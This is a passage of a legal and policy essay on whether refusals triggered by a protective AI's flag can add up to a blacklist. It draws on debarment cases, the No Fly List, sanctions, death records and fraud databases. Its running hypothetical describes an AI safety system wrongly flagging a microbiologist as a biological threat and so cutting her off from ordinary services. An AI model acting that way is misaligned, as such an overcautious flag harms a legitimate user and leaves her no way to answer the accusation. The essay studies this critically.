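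| Ten: also payment processor, bank, landlord, phone company and email provider | A borderline case, because each lost service makes others harder to replace | A blacklist covering most of ordinary life |

The borderline case arises because essential services depend on one another. A new bank might want a phone number and proof of address, a landlord might want bank statements, and a phone company might want a bank account to bill. Even if each would normally accept her, she might not be able to meet any of their requirements after losing all ten services at once.

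How long the refusals last and whether she can get them reversed could change the assessment of every row. If the AI's operator told her about the flag the same day, and a reviewer read about the fan speed and removed it, ten refusals might mean a bad week. If nobody told her anything, the refusals could last for years. She might then be worse off than a formally debarred contractor, who at least receives notice of the charges.

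The microbiologist would also struggle to prove that her refusals had a common source. Art Metal could question GSA's officials under oath, and their answers showed that the cancelled contract and the frozen bids were part of the same decision. She would have ten refusals from ten companies, perhaps without reasons. NCL's experience suggests that a pattern of refusals alone might not persuade a court.

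### Whether intent matters

British construction companies deliberately kept a blacklist of building workers, but nobody intends to exclude the microbiologist from ordinary life. Each service wants to avoid one risk, and the AI's developer wants to help it do so.

The cases mostly treat intent as evidence of a ban rather than as a requirement for one. GSA's officials chose to cancel Art Metal's contracts "for convenience" because a lawyer had warned them that they might lack adequate grounds for a debarment. Their testimony helped Art Metal by showing the District Court what the cancellation was for. But Old Dominion won without alleging bad faith. Similarly, under the test in *Smith v. Doe*, a law can be a punishment because of its effects even if the legislature meant only to regulate.

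A 2003 appeal ruling gives some support to a stricter view. Midpage summarises it as requiring "systemic agency action to preclude future contracts", which could mean the agency must be trying to exclude the contractor. If that intent were also required of protective AI, almost no case of cumulative exclusion would count as a blacklist.

Intent is more relevant to blame. An employee who flags a personal enemy deserves a harsher response than engineers whose classifier misread a question about dry air. Knowledge also matters, because if the developer learns that the flag is wrong and leaves it in place, it can no longer call her exclusion an accident.

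### The case for judging each refusal alone

Freedom of contract is the most obvious reason to reject any test that adds refusals together. Businesses may generally choose their customers. If a bank may refuse the microbiologist, it is hard to see why it should lose that right because nine competitors have already refused her. The test would require the tenth bank to serve her, but not the first nine, only because they refused her sooner. To find out whether it was the tenth, a bank would have to ask the others about her, which would spread the suspicion further.

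The procurement cases don't fully answer this objection. The officers in Okinawa and Yokohama both worked for the US government, so it was natural to count their refusals together. Ten banks have different owners, and none is responsible for the others' decisions.

A partial answer is that the refusals can be judged together without forcing anyone to serve the microbiologist. GSA also argued that it had no obligation to give Art Metal a contract. Greene agreed, but still found that GSA had imposed a ban without following the required procedure. Old Dominion won a right to answer the charges, though this did not entitle it to sell milk. By analogy, the main duty would fall on the common source of the refusals, either the AI developer or whoever keeps the list. That source would have to tell the microbiologist about its judgment and consider her reply, but each bank could still refuse her for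 its own reasons.

Freedom of contract also carries less weight when the banks haven't really made separate choices. If all ten refuse whomever the model flags, they have handed that part of the decision to one company. If they decide independently, the refusals have no common source and aren't a blacklist under the five criteria, but she still has no bank account. Helping her would then require a duty to serve people in her position, which would interfere with the banks' freedom much more than a duty to explain.

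Under American constitutional law, she wouldn't be entitled even to the explanation, because due process rules bind governments and not private companies. The majority and the dissent in *Paul v. Davis* agreed on this. The majority noted that if a private individual had made the same accusation, Davis would have had only a defamation claim under state law. Brennan wrote in his dissent that a robber who ties up a homeowner and searches the house commits a crime but doesn't violate the owner's constitutional rights, whereas police officers who did the same in a drug investigation might.

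If a government ordered the ten services to refuse the microbiologist, she could therefore argue that it owed her notice and a hearing, as Constantineau did and as people on the no-fly list have since done. If the government only sent the services a warning, she would be in much the same position as Davis. If the warning came from an AI company, she would need some other law, such as defamation. That might not help her much either, because "possible biological threat" is a vaguer accusation than "active shoplifter", and the company could reply that it had only reported a possibility.

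## No-fly lists and other government lists that private services apply

If a government flagged the microbiologist, it would have more legal duties to her than a company would, though it might not meet them in practice. People on US government lists have tested those duties in court for about twenty years, with mixed results. Their experience also shows that a list can become harsher when private businesses apply it, because banks, insurers and car dealers sometimes turn people away when the law doesn't require it.

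### How a name gets onto the watchlist

The US terrorist watchlist holds names, birth dates, fingerprints and other details of people whom the government links to terrorism. The FBI's Threat Screening Center, called the Terrorist Screening Center until March 2025, maintains the list. *Terrorist Watchlist*, an August 2025 report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how people are added to the list. Intelligence and federal law enforcement agencies nominate them. Nominations for international terrorism pass through a classified database at the National Counterterrorism Center, while only the FBI can nominate someone for purely domestic terrorism. The Threat Screening Center makes the final decision on both kinds.

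To put someone on the terrorist watchlist, officials normally need a reasonable suspicion that the person is engaged in terrorism, has been, or intends to be. According to The Cipher Brief's *How the Terrorist Watchlist Works*, that suspicion must rest on rational inferences from "articulable intelligence or information", and opening a file on someone isn't enough. The standard is far lower than the one for a criminal conviction, and no judge checks beforehand whether it has been met. Some people who don't meet it are listed as exceptions because they have connections to suspected terrorists.

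The No Fly List is a small part of the watchlist and has stricter criteria. A person on it must also pose a threat of terrorism against an aircraft, the US homeland or a US government facility abroad, or be capable of violent terrorism elsewhere. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorist Screening Database and Preventing Terrorist Travel*, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) checks everyone flying to or from a US airport. People on the No Fly List can't board those flights or any that cross US airspace. People on two less severe lists can usually fly after extra screening.

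Federal agencies also consult the watchlist when they decide on passports, visas, security clearances, credentials for transport workers and background checks for firearms. GAO notes that a listing doesn't automatically disqualify anyone from these benefits. A police officer who stops a listed driver receives a warning to approach with caution and call the Center. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorist Watchlist*, some foreign governments and "certain private entities" also receive watchlist information.

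The U.S. terrorism watchlist began with about 120,000 people and had 1.16 million by 2017. More recent estimates differ widely. Axios' *About 2 million people now on U.S. terrorism watchlist* (2023) relayed a CBS investigation that put it at about 2 million. Just Security's *Oversight Board’s Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul* reports that a federal privacy oversight board counted more than a million in January 2025, including about 6,000 Americans. The two estimates may count different things.

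The list has grown since then, partly because the government widened its definition of a terrorist. After the Trump administration designated drug cartels as terrorist organisations, officials added more than 85,000 identities in 2025 to the database that feeds the watchlist, according to Fox News' *US blocks 10K narcoterrorists as terror watchlist swells by 85K in 2025*. Giaritelli (2026), in *12,000 suspected terrorists anticipated at US border in 2026*, reports that border officials were on course to encounter 12,292 known or suspected terrorists that year, and attributes a sixteenfold rise to the cartel designations. Many of these people may have been criminals all along, but an agency that sees only the label "terrorist" will respond to them differently than if they were labelled criminals.

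The FBI is also considering AI for this work. In March 2026 it asked vendors about a predictive system for the Threat Screening Center, according to Reason's *Minority Report* (2026). *Minority Report* interprets the request as a plan to predict who might be a terrorist, but the passage it quotes is more ambiguous. The passage describes software that would compare new data with existing records to predict "where additional relevant information may be derived". The FBI also asked for traceable sources, which could let a reviewer see what a prediction was based on. The FBI declined to comment, and its request for information does not commit it to buying a system.

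Reason also reports that the Center's focus has moved towards domestic dissent. In a separate claim, two anonymous officials say that federal agencies keep more than a dozen secret lists of protesters and other people. Common Dreams' *'She's Lying'* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has denied having a database of people accused of domestic terrorism.

### Getting a name off the list

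The government generally refuses to confirm or deny that someone is on the watchlist. A traveller who keeps having trouble can apply to the DHS redress programme, which passes any watchlist complaint to the Threat Screening Center.

GAO examined about 20,000 applications that US citizens, nationals and permanent residents made between December 2021 and September 2023. Only 289 concerned the watchlist, since most applicants had run into something else, such as random screening. Officials removed 88 of these 289 applicants from the list, moved nine to a less severe part of it, and made no change for 171. The other 21 had never been on the list, but screeners had confused them with someone who was.

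About 41% of these applicants therefore had a mistaken identity or an entry that officials decided to change. People who apply aren't typical of everyone on the list, so this isn't the list's error rate. Some removals may also reflect new circumstances rather than an original mistake. But someone who doesn't know she is listed has little reason to apply. Axios reports that officials told CBS some people should probably come off the list, but the Center lacked the staff to audit every file regularly.

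An American whom an airline refuses to board can also ask the government to confirm that she is on the No Fly List and, where possible, to explain why. Nine people did so in the period GAO studied. By the end of that period, officials had downgraded one person, and the other eight cases were still open. GAO made 24 recommendations, including that the agencies set deadlines for handling complaints. By August 2025, the agencies had carried out one of the 24.

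Suing can get a quicker response. If someone who has complained to the redress programme also sues, the Center gives the relevant agencies ten days to send any updates that might affect her status. She may then come off the list without a court ruling.

A traveller whom screeners have confused with a suspect has a better remedy than any the microbiologist could expect. The traveller can get a number to enter whenever she books a flight, and the TSA adds her to a list of cleared people, so she doesn't have to persuade each airline separately.

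### What four lawsuits established

Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, tried to fly out of San Francisco in January 2005. Police handcuffed and detained her because she was on the No Fly List. An FBI agent had meant to keep her off it but had filled in the nomination form the wrong way round. He discovered his mistake only when lawyers questioned him in 2013. Ibrahim flew out the next day, but the State Department then revoked her visa and later refused to give her a new one.

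In *Ibrahim v. DHS* (2014), William Alsup, a federal judge in California, ruled that due process entitled Ibrahim to a correction. He compared bad information in the government's linked databases to a bad credit report that never goes away, and he ordered officials to trace the error through those databases and remove it. The ruling didn't get her a visa. It was also easier to reach than most such rulings would be, because the government conceded that she posed no threat and the mistake was clerical. A judge would find it much harder to rule that an agent had misjudged someone's intentions.

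In *Latif v. Holder* (2014), thirteen people who couldn't board flights challenged the redress process. The government had answered their applications without confirming whether they were on the list or giving reasons. Judge Anna Brown, in Oregon, held that this violated due process because people can't answer an accusation without knowing what it is. She left the government to design a better procedure, and it began letting applicants ask for confirmation and reasons. In *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), an appeals court found the new procedure adequate for the plaintiffs who remained on the list, even though the government still withheld some of its evidence.

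People on the wider watchlist have done worse in court. In *Elhady v. Kable* (2021), 23 Americans complained of long searches and detentions at airports and borders. A trial judge ruled for them, but the Fourth Circuit reversed. It held that delays and inconvenience hadn't deprived them of their freedom to travel, since they could still fly or drive. They also failed the stigma-plus test from the previous section, because the government keeps the list secret and so hadn't publicly branded them as terrorists. During the case, the government had disclosed that more than 1,400 private bodies, such as hospital and university security forces, could access watchlist data.

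The appeals court considered the travel delays and the damage to reputation separately and found neither sufficient. That approach would be a problem for someone who argues that many modest burdens add up. The ruling also lets the government benefit from its own secrecy, although the court didn't decide that any of the 23 people belonged on the list.

Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, alleged that FBI agents in Sudan told him he was on the No Fly List and offered to remove him if he became an informant. The government took him off the list in 2016, during his lawsuit, and argued that this ended the case. It promised not to relist him "based on the currently available information". In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the US Supreme Court unanimously let the case continue because the promise didn't rule out relisting him if he did the same things again. The Court didn't decide whether officials had been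 wrong to list him or what they had to disclose.

The same problem could arise with a company's flag. If a protective AI's operator cleared the microbiologist without admitting why it had flagged her, she couldn't know whether another question about dry air would get her flagged again.

### The security case for secrecy

The strict confidentiality that frustrated these plaintiffs has a serious purpose. The Terrorist Screening Center argued that revealing who was listed could show terrorist organisations which members officials were likely to question or detain. Suppose a group has ten members and the government knows about seven. If all ten could check their status, the group would send one of the other three. The reasons for a listing can be even more sensitive, because they may point to an informant or a method of surveillance. GAO, citing government documents, reports that a suspect who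 learns the reasons might destroy evidence or change how he communicates.

The argument for secrecy is weaker for the No Fly List than for the wider watchlist. A person who can't board a plane already has good evidence that he is on the No Fly List, and a group could test its members by booking tickets, so confirming his status tells him little. An extra search is weaker evidence that someone is on the wider watchlist, because officials also search people at random.

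The same distinction applies to a protective AI. The microbiologist already has ten refusals, so telling her that a biological-risk flag caused them would give away little, but explaining exactly which question triggered the flag and how she could have phrased it safely would help an attacker. The operator could tell her that the flag exists and what general subject it concerns, without revealing the rule behind it, so that she could at least explain the air filters.

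### A name match at a car dealership

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) publishes a list of terrorists, drug traffickers and others with whom Americans generally may not do business. The list is public, but deciding whether a customer is the person listed is difficult, and many businesses pay someone else to do it.

In 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car from a Nissan dealer in California. The dealer ordered a credit report from TransUnion, and the report contained an alert that his name matched one on OFAC's list. A salesman told Ramirez that the dealership wouldn't sell to him because he was on a terrorist list, and his wife bought the car in her own name. Ramirez wasn't on the list. TransUnion's software had compared only first and last names, not other details such as birth dates.

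Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts in their files, and a jury awarded them more than $60 million. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that most of them couldn't claim damages in federal court. The Court found that 1,853 of them had suffered a concrete harm because TransUnion had sent their reports to businesses during the period at issue. The other 6,332 had the same misleading alert, but there was no evidence that TransUnion had sent it to anyone in that period. The majority compared these alerts to a defamatory letter that its writer leaves in a desk drawer. The parties later settled for about $9 million.

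The decision limits who can sue but doesn't excuse careless matching. On the majority's reasoning, someone falsely flagged in a database might have to wait until a business received the flag before seeking damages, and by then she might already have lost a flat or a loan. The case also shows how a private intermediary can widen the effect of a government list. OFAC had listed particular individuals, and TransUnion's product cast suspicion on thousands of other people who shared their names.

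### The judges who lost their bank cards

Checking birth dates would have cleared Ramirez, but it can't help the sanctioned judges of the International Criminal Court (ICC), because OFAC's list identifies them correctly.

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries people for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. The United States isn't a member and denies that the court has jurisdiction over Americans or Israelis. In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions on people involved in efforts to prosecute Americans or Israelis. The administration sanctioned four judges that June and two more in August, including Kimberly Prost of Canada, according to JURIST's *US imposes sanctions on two ICC judges who rejected Israeli challenge* (2025). NPR's *What life under U.S. sanctions looks like for one ICC judge* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the administration had sanctioned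 nine of the court's 18 judges and several prosecutors. In October 2026 it announced sanctions on the court itself, according to *Federal Judge Permanently Bars Trump From Penalizing Groups Working With the ICC* (Akram-Boshar, 2026).

Prost and two colleagues describe the rules in their lawsuit, *Prost v. Trump* (2026). Americans and American companies may not provide the judges with funds, goods or services. Violators face a civil penalty of up to $377,700 or twice the transaction's value, whichever is greater, and individuals can go to prison for up to 20 years. The order also lets the government sanction foreigners who give a listed person material support.

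Some of the judges' losses follow directly from those rules. Beti Hohler, a Slovenian judge, told the European Parliament that her Apple, Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal accounts closed overnight without notice, according to ERR's *Mitmed ICC kohtunikud jäid USA sanktsioonide hammasrataste vahele*, which relays a report in The Times. All four companies are American, so the order restricts what they may do for her.

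Other losses come from what Prost calls "massive overcompliance". She told NPR that AXA, the French company that insures the court's staff, refuses to pay her health claims although US sanctions don't legally require it to refuse. A Dutch bank cancelled the credit card of another judge, Luz del Carmen Ibáñez Carranza, according to Vedomosti's *Судьи МУС пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов в Amazon и Google из-за санкций* (2026), which relays an interview in The Guardian. Realtid's *Stängda konton* reports that European banks aren't necessarily bound by US rules but assess the risk themselves.

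Their caution is easy to understand. Suppose a company earns $200 a year from a customer and expects a $377,700 penalty if regulators decide that serving her was a violation. It would lose money on average if the chance of a penalty were above about 1 in 1,900 a year. Regulators can impose less, but even a tenth of that penalty would raise the threshold to only about 1 in 190. A lawyer's opinion that serving her is probably legal wouldn't bring the risk that low. A European bank may be more afraid of losing its business with American banks, which is worth far more than one judge's account.

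The restrictions also affect people who are not under sanctions. Ibáñez Carranza said that her daughter, who lives in another part of the world and has no connection with the court, had her visa cancelled by the United States and lost her Google accounts. According to ERR, Francesca Albanese, a UN human rights expert under the same sanctions, said that companies cancel other people's bookings if her name appears on them.

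Foreign governments' disapproval has done little to stop this. In October 2026 Britain joined eight other countries in condemning the sanctions. Prost still couldn't transfer money or use Google Maps on a visit to London, and contacting the British authorities didn't solve the problem, according to Novara Media's *ICC Judge Loses Access to Funds in UK Due to US Sanctions* (2026).

American courts have helped the judges only slightly. On 23 November 2026 Judge Jesse Furman, in New York, refused to block the sanctions while the judges' lawsuit continues. *Judge Refuses To Block Trump’s Sanctions On ICC Judges Who Targeted US* (Fredly, 2026) reports that he dismissed all their claims except one, that the decisions to sanction them were arbitrary or an abuse of discretion. The dismissed claims included a Fifth Amendment challenge to the freezing of two judges' New York bank accounts. He couldn't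 yet say that the surviving claim was likely to succeed, partly because he didn't have the government's record of its reasons. He called the sanctions a sharp departure from American tradition, but said the court was "not free to second-guess" that departure (JNS, *International Criminal Court judges lose bid to block Trump sanctions*).

In a separate ruling that day, Furman protected people who provide sanctioned people with speech-based services, such as legal briefs and evidence. Common Dreams' *'Landmark' Ruling Bars Trump From Punishing Americans Who Work With ICC* reports that he extended this protection beyond the groups that had sued. The ruling doesn't require banks to reopen accounts or insurers to pay claims. Another judge had provisionally blocked the sanctions on Albanese in May, according to Executive Functions, but a lawyer JNS interviewed in November still spoke of them as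 in force.

Prost herself reviewed requests from people who wanted to come off the UN's al-Qaeda sanctions list, as its first ombudsperson from 2010 to 2015.

### Living people in the death file

In April 2025 The New York Times reported that the Trump administration had added more than 6,000 living immigrants to a Social Security database of the dead. The Social Security Administration shares death records with other agencies and, with some restrictions, with banks and credit bureaus, which use them to catch people using a dead person's identity. Being listed can therefore make it hard to hold a bank account, get credit, work legally or receive benefits. The agency's acting head, Leland Dudek, wrote to staff that the immigrants' "financial lives" would end. Officials hoped this would persuade the immigrants to leave.

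The administration said the people had criminal records or links to terrorism. Newspapers reported that the names included minors and that a senior Social Security official had objected to the plan and lost his post.

The immigrants' names went into a database that businesses trusted for a different purpose. A bank can weigh a fraud warning against what it knows about the customer, but a record of death leaves no room for that judgment. The bank has no reason to suspect that immigration policy is behind the record, so it is even less likely to spot the problem than a bank that receives a vague flag for biological risk.

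The agency also declares living people dead by accident. It has said that fewer than a third of one per cent of the roughly three million deaths reported to it each year need correcting, which could still mean several thousand people. Someone wrongly listed as dead can take identification to a Social Security office and get a letter to show to banks and other institutions, but may have to explain the mistake to each of them. An immigrant the government wants to deport might reasonably be afraid to visit a federal office.

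### How closely these lists resemble cumulative exclusion

The five criteria for a blacklist separate the four kinds of listing fairly clearly.

| | Breadth | Essential services | Duration | Common source | Recourse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Fly listing | All flights to, from or over the US | Air travel | No fixed end | The watchlist | Redress programme, then the courts |
| False match to OFAC's list | Businesses that rely on the alert | Mainly credit | Until someone corrects the match | One matching program | A dispute with the bureau, and damages in some cases |
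| Sanctions on a judge | American companies and many foreign ones | Banking, insurance, travel and online services | No fixed end | OFAC's list | A lawsuit, with little success so far |
| False death record | Institutions that check death records | Banking, credit, work and benefits | Until someone corrects the record | The death file | A visit to the agency, then to each institution |

The No Fly List excludes people from a single service. Ramirez's alert could have excluded him more broadly if every lender had treated it as his dealer did, but his family still got the car. The sanctions and the death records are much closer to the microbiologist's ten refusals, because either can disrupt most of a person's ordinary life.

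Three features of these lists would probably carry over to a protective AI. People on the watchlist often can't find out why officials stop them, and a company worried about helping attackers might be equally reluctant to explain. The error about Ibrahim affected her visa as well as her flight because the databases were connected, so no official had to repeat the mistake. Correction was slow even with a court's full attention, and she waited nine years for a ruling about a badly completed form.

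The comparison is weaker in other ways. Losing access to flights is serious, but the No Fly List doesn't directly close bank accounts. The judges and the immigrants lost many services at once because officials wanted that result. Their cases show how thoroughly a person can be excluded when services are linked, but they are poor evidence that this would happen by accident. Ibrahim's case is better evidence of accidental exclusion, though it involved government databases rather than ten unrelated companies.

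The microbiologist would also lack the constitutional due process claim that Ibrahim and the *Latif* plaintiffs won with, since a private AI company doesn't owe her due process. Losing that claim would matter more if her case resembled theirs, because due process helped people who could point to a clear mistake or a total ban on flying. It did little for the Americans in *Elhady* and has so far done nothing for the judges.

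Companies also have a stronger reason to obey a sanctions list than they would to obey an AI company's flag, because dealing with a sanctioned person can be a crime. A bank could ignore the microbiologist's flag without breaking the law. That might change if regulators or courts began to hold banks liable for serving a flagged customer who later caused harm. Like the judges' insurers and card issuers, a bank would then have to weigh a small fee against a small chance of a very large penalty.

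## Shared fraud databases

British banks already search shared databases for fraud flags from other companies, but no law orders them to refuse a flagged applicant, as sanctions law might. These flags are advisory, meaning that they should inform a decision without settling it. A flag becomes decisive if the companies that see it refuse nearly everyone who has one. The microbiologist would have ten chances to explain the fan speed if her flag were advisory, but none if it were decisive.

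### How someone gets a Cifas marker

Cifas is a British non-profit that runs the National Fraud Database. Its nearly 800 members include banks, retailers, insurers and telecoms companies, according to Cifas' *Fraudscape 2026* (2026). They search the database when someone applies for a product, and sometimes when they review an existing customer. In exchange, they must add their own fraud cases to it.

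Cifas' *National Fraud Database Principles* allow a member to file a case only if it has reasonable grounds to believe that someone has committed or attempted a fraud or financial crime. The evidence must be "clear, relevant and rigorous", and the conduct must fit one of the database's case types. Normally the member must also have refused, withdrawn or closed a product because of the fraud.

The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between British customers and financial firms, applies this standard strictly. It expects a bank to have more than suspicion, and enough evidence to confidently report the customer to the police. A bank shouldn't mark someone who acted unwittingly.

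The microbiologist's question about dry air would fall well short of that standard. She hasn't deceived anyone, and a 0.5% chance that she is a threat is too small to report to the police. But Cifas says it also runs an Intelligence Service, to which members can submit information that doesn't meet the criteria for its databases.

Once a case meets the standard, the member has to file it. A bank that catches an 18-year-old knowingly lending his account to a criminal can't decide that losing the account is punishment enough.

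A marker that accuses someone of fraud normally lasts six years. Lipson's *Locked out*, an investigation for the consumer group Which?, found that the company filing a marker doesn't have to tell the person. Members must warn customers in a privacy notice that they may share fraud records, but the notice doesn't tell a customer when she has been marked. The marker doesn't appear on her credit report either, so she may discover it only after several companies have turned her away.

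Cifas members filed more than 444,000 cases in 2025, the most in any year. They filed another 220,000 in the first half of 2026, according to Cifas' *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026). Most of these cases don't accuse the person they name, because more than half involve identity fraud, in which a criminal uses someone else's details. Cifas has members record the victims too, clearly distinguished from suspects. These protective markers should lapse within 13 months, according to one decision by the Financial Ombudsman Service.

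Members file a marker for "misuse of facility" when they accuse a genuine account holder of misusing her own account. These markers are the ones most like the microbiologist's flag. Members filed more than 106,000 of them in 2025, 43% more than the year before. Many concern money mules, people who let criminals move stolen money through their accounts. In the first half of 2026, 57% of the people in mule cases were under 30, and 17% were under 21.

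### What pooling achieves

Cifas' *National Fraud Database legitimate interests assessment* argues that fraudsters work across industries, apply in large numbers and look for whichever organisation has a weakness. A phone company that catches someone using forged documents can warn a lender that would otherwise see nothing wrong with the application. A record of identity theft can also stop criminals from opening more accounts in the victim's name. Cifas adds that, without this sharing, customers would pay for the extra fraud through higher prices.

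Cifas claims that its services helped members prevent more than £2.4 billion in losses in 2025. This is Cifas's own estimate, and it doesn't show how much of that fraud members would have caught with their own checks, or how many of the fraudsters succeeded elsewhere. Claimed savings rose by half from £1.6 billion in 2022, while recorded cases rose by about 9%, so something other than case volume must explain most of the increase. Pooling very probably prevents some fraud, but these figures can't show how much.

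Identity fraud is common, which also suggests a limit to any list of names, because a criminal with stolen details can apply as someone who has no marker. A student who lends out her own account has only her own name to apply under, so the list may stop her more reliably than it stops the person who recruited her.

### What members do with a match

Under its rules, Cifas requires members to interpret a match proportionately, given the product and how much risk they are willing to accept. A bank might therefore refuse a £20,000 loan to an applicant with a marker but let her have a basic account with no overdraft. In the published principle, Cifas doesn't mention asking the applicant for her account of events or contacting the company that filed the marker, though it says in its assessment that a refusal comes "after an investigation".

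A company that refuses someone over a fraud marker may be relying on another company's investigation. In a guest post that Cifas (2018) published on its website, Nick White, an analyst at a fraud-software company, welcomed a rule change that let members refuse people automatically based on the database. He also asked how a company could show that a human reviewer would have reached the same decision. LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *How automated fraud decisioning helps car finance companies* describes a lender, Advantage Finance, that now automates more refusals based on matches to the database. The software also files the lender's fraud cases automatically. LexisNexis, which sells the software, says that tighter matching reduced the number of good customers wrongly linked to a marker. But better matching can only show that the applicant is the person in the record, not that the record is correct.

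Cifas's standard notice for members' customers also warns that a company may refuse someone service or a job if it "or a fraud prevention agency" determines that they are a risk. On that wording, a company can refuse someone without reaching its own conclusion about them.

Complaints to the Financial Ombudsman Service show that a fraud marker can affect a person's dealings with other companies. TSB marked a woman over a disputed standing order. The ombudsman thought a glitch might explain it, because she had been expecting a genuine payment from her grandmother, but by then other companies had closed her accounts because of the marker. Another TSB customer said other institutions had started closing his accounts after the bank marked him, although an investigator thought TSB had acted reasonably. In a third case, an employer withdrew a job offer, citing a marker, but the applicant had also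 defaulted on at least three debts, so he might have lost the job anyway.

These cases show that markers can be decisive, but not how often, because someone whom a bank accepts despite a marker has little to complain about. Lipson reports that many providers are likely to reject a marked applicant, though some are more lenient or will offer a basic account. The best measure would be the share of marked applicants whom members accept anyway, but Cifas' announcements of its 2025 and 2026 figures don't include that share.

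A bank has a financial reason not to review database matches, and that reason gets stronger as the database gets more reliable. Suppose that 100 applicants match the database, 95 of them are fraudsters, and a proper review costs £40. Reviewing all 100 would cost the bank £4,000 and find five good customers, or £800 each. If an ordinary customer earns the bank £50 a year, it would need 16 years to recover the cost. If half of the matches were wrong, each good customer would cost only £80 to find, and the bank would recover the cost in under two years. A company that uses an accurate database can therefore save money by treating every match as final, but then nobody considers the cases of the few people wrongly listed.

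British banks have had another reason to be cautious since October 2024, when new rules began requiring the bank that receives a scam payment to pay half of the victim's refund in most cases.

### Wrong markers and how people remove them

The ombudsman received at least 1,155 complaints that mentioned Cifas in 2022–23 and upheld 31% of those it decided, according to figures Lipson obtained from it. If that rate held for all of them, about 360 people won their complaints. Cifas replied that overturned cases were extremely few compared with the 409,000 its members had recorded in 2022, but that total includes the records of impersonated victims. The 360 would be about 0.5% of the roughly 70,000 misuse markers that members added in a year.

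The true error rate is probably below 31%, since people with strong cases are more likely to complain, and a complainant can win because the bank's evidence was weak rather than because she was innocent. It is probably above 0.5%, because many marked people don't know they have a marker and others give up. Even 0.5% of the misuse markers filed in 2025 would be more than 500 people, each facing up to six years of refusals.

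Some banks also make more mistakes than others. In 2018–19 and 2019–20, the ombudsman upheld more than half of the complaints against TSB about Cifas markers, according to Which?'s *Some banks wrongly closing customer accounts in more than three in 10*. TSB replied that incorrect judgments were "highly exceptional" and that its record was improving. A lender that refuses everyone with a marker trusts a careless bank's judgment as much as a careful bank's.

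To contest a marker, a person first asks Cifas for the data it holds on her, which is free. Cifas then sends her to the company that filed the marker, and reviews the case only if she is unhappy with that company's final answer. In 2016 Cifas received 109 complaints against fraud cases, and 13% succeeded, according to its *Consumer Affairs*. If the company is a financial firm, she can also go to the ombudsman, which can't hear complaints against Cifas itself. After that she would have to sue. Tim Thomas, a lawyer who handles such disputes, told Lipson that this is extremely expensive. One of his clients waited two years for an entry to be removed.

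The Financial Ombudsman Service puts much of the burden of justifying a fraud marker on the bank. According to its *Fraud markers*, a bank defending a marker must explain why it thinks the customer took part in fraud rather than being an innocent party, and produce evidence such as call recordings, account statements and electronic records of how the payments were authorised. Few people on government watchlists could make an agency explain and support its decision in this way.

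Winning a complaint doesn't undo all of a marker's effects, though. The ombudsman Rippengale (2025) ordered Santander to remove a marker that had made it harder for a man to remortgage, and to pay him £200. TSB had to pay £500 to the woman with the disputed standing order. In another Financial Ombudsman Service case, a company called SMF agreed to pay a man £300 over a marker, but he said this didn't fairly reflect the marker's effect on him. An order against the bank that filed a marker doesn't oblige other banks to reopen accounts they closed because of the marker.

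Sometimes a marker stays active after a person has been told it was removed. The Financial Ombudsman Service describes a man who was told by the credit bureau Experian that it had removed the markers on his file. Another bank then closed one of his accounts because of a Cifas marker. When he asked Cifas, he learned that four entries were still active. He found out only because he had asked the other bank for his data.

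### Weighing the harm before sharing a name

Dutch banks and insurers share a protocol that requires a bank to consider the effects on a person before it warns others about her. Each institution keeps an incident register for its own security staff. It can also put a name in an external reference register, which other participants can search. They learn only whether there is a match. Their security staff then contact the institution that made the entry to find out what happened.

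Before adding someone to the external register, an institution must have evidence of serious misconduct, judge that the industry's interest in the warning outweighs the harm it may do to the person, and choose a suitable length for the entry, up to eight years. A Dutch bank could close the account of the 18-year-old who lent it out without registering him, or register him for only two years. If he thinks the bank got the balance wrong, he can ask a court or Kifid, the Dutch complaints body for financial services, to remove or shorten the entry.

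The obvious weakness of the Dutch rule is that the bank that lost the money also judges proportionality. Still, the rule requires someone to consider the combined effect of refusals before any other company has refused the person. Under Cifas' rules, each member that reads a record has to consider proportionality only for its own product, so no member has to consider how six years of refusals would affect a teenager.

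The United States relies more on telling people after they are refused. ChexSystems, an agency that many banks consult before opening an account, collects reports of accounts that banks closed for unpaid overdrafts or suspected fraud. It usually keeps them for five years. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a bank that refuses someone because of a ChexSystems report has to tell her and name the agency. She can then get a free copy of the report and dispute it. The agency normally has 30 days to investigate, and must delete or correct anything it can't verify.

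If British law required the same notice, a person flagged in a database would learn where to look after her first refusal instead of her fifth. But the Act mainly protects people against false reports. Someone who did leave a small overdraft unpaid four years ago has no error to dispute, even if it is harsh for every bank in town to refuse her over it.

In 2014 and 2015, New York's attorney general reached agreements with Capital One, Citibank and Santander to change how they used ChexSystems. Past overdraft problems would no longer routinely keep people from opening accounts, though the banks would still screen for fraud. The agreements suggest that at least some large banks had been treating an advisory report as decisive, and that they could stop without anyone changing the database.

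| | Cifas | Dutch external register | ChexSystems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual length of an entry | Six years | Up to eight years | Five years |
| Who considers the harm to the person | Each company that finds a match, for its own product | The institution making the entry | Nobody has to |
| When she finds out | Often after several refusals | Normally when the institution makes the entry | After a refusal based on the report |
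| Where she can complain | The filing company, Cifas, the ombudsman | The institution, Kifid, the courts | ChexSystems, the bank that reported her, the courts |

### EU rules on relying on another bank's suspicion

The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation of 2024 has more detailed rules than Cifas on how a bank may use a shared suspicion. Article 75, which applies from July 2027, lets banks and other regulated businesses form partnerships to exchange information about higher-risk customers. A member may not rely solely on information from other members to meet its own legal duties, and it must assess that information before using it to make a decision that affects a customer.

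If shared information contributes to a refusal, the bank must keep a record of which partnership supplied it. Partnership members may share AI-generated findings only if humans adequately oversaw the process.

That record gives only limited information about provenance. A bank with warnings from two partnerships would know which partnerships supplied them, but it couldn't tell from the names alone that both warnings began with one bank's mistake. The duty to assess could also become a formality. An employee who reads "suspected mule", checks the customer's date of birth and presses a button has arguably made an assessment, and supervisors would have to decide whether that is enough.

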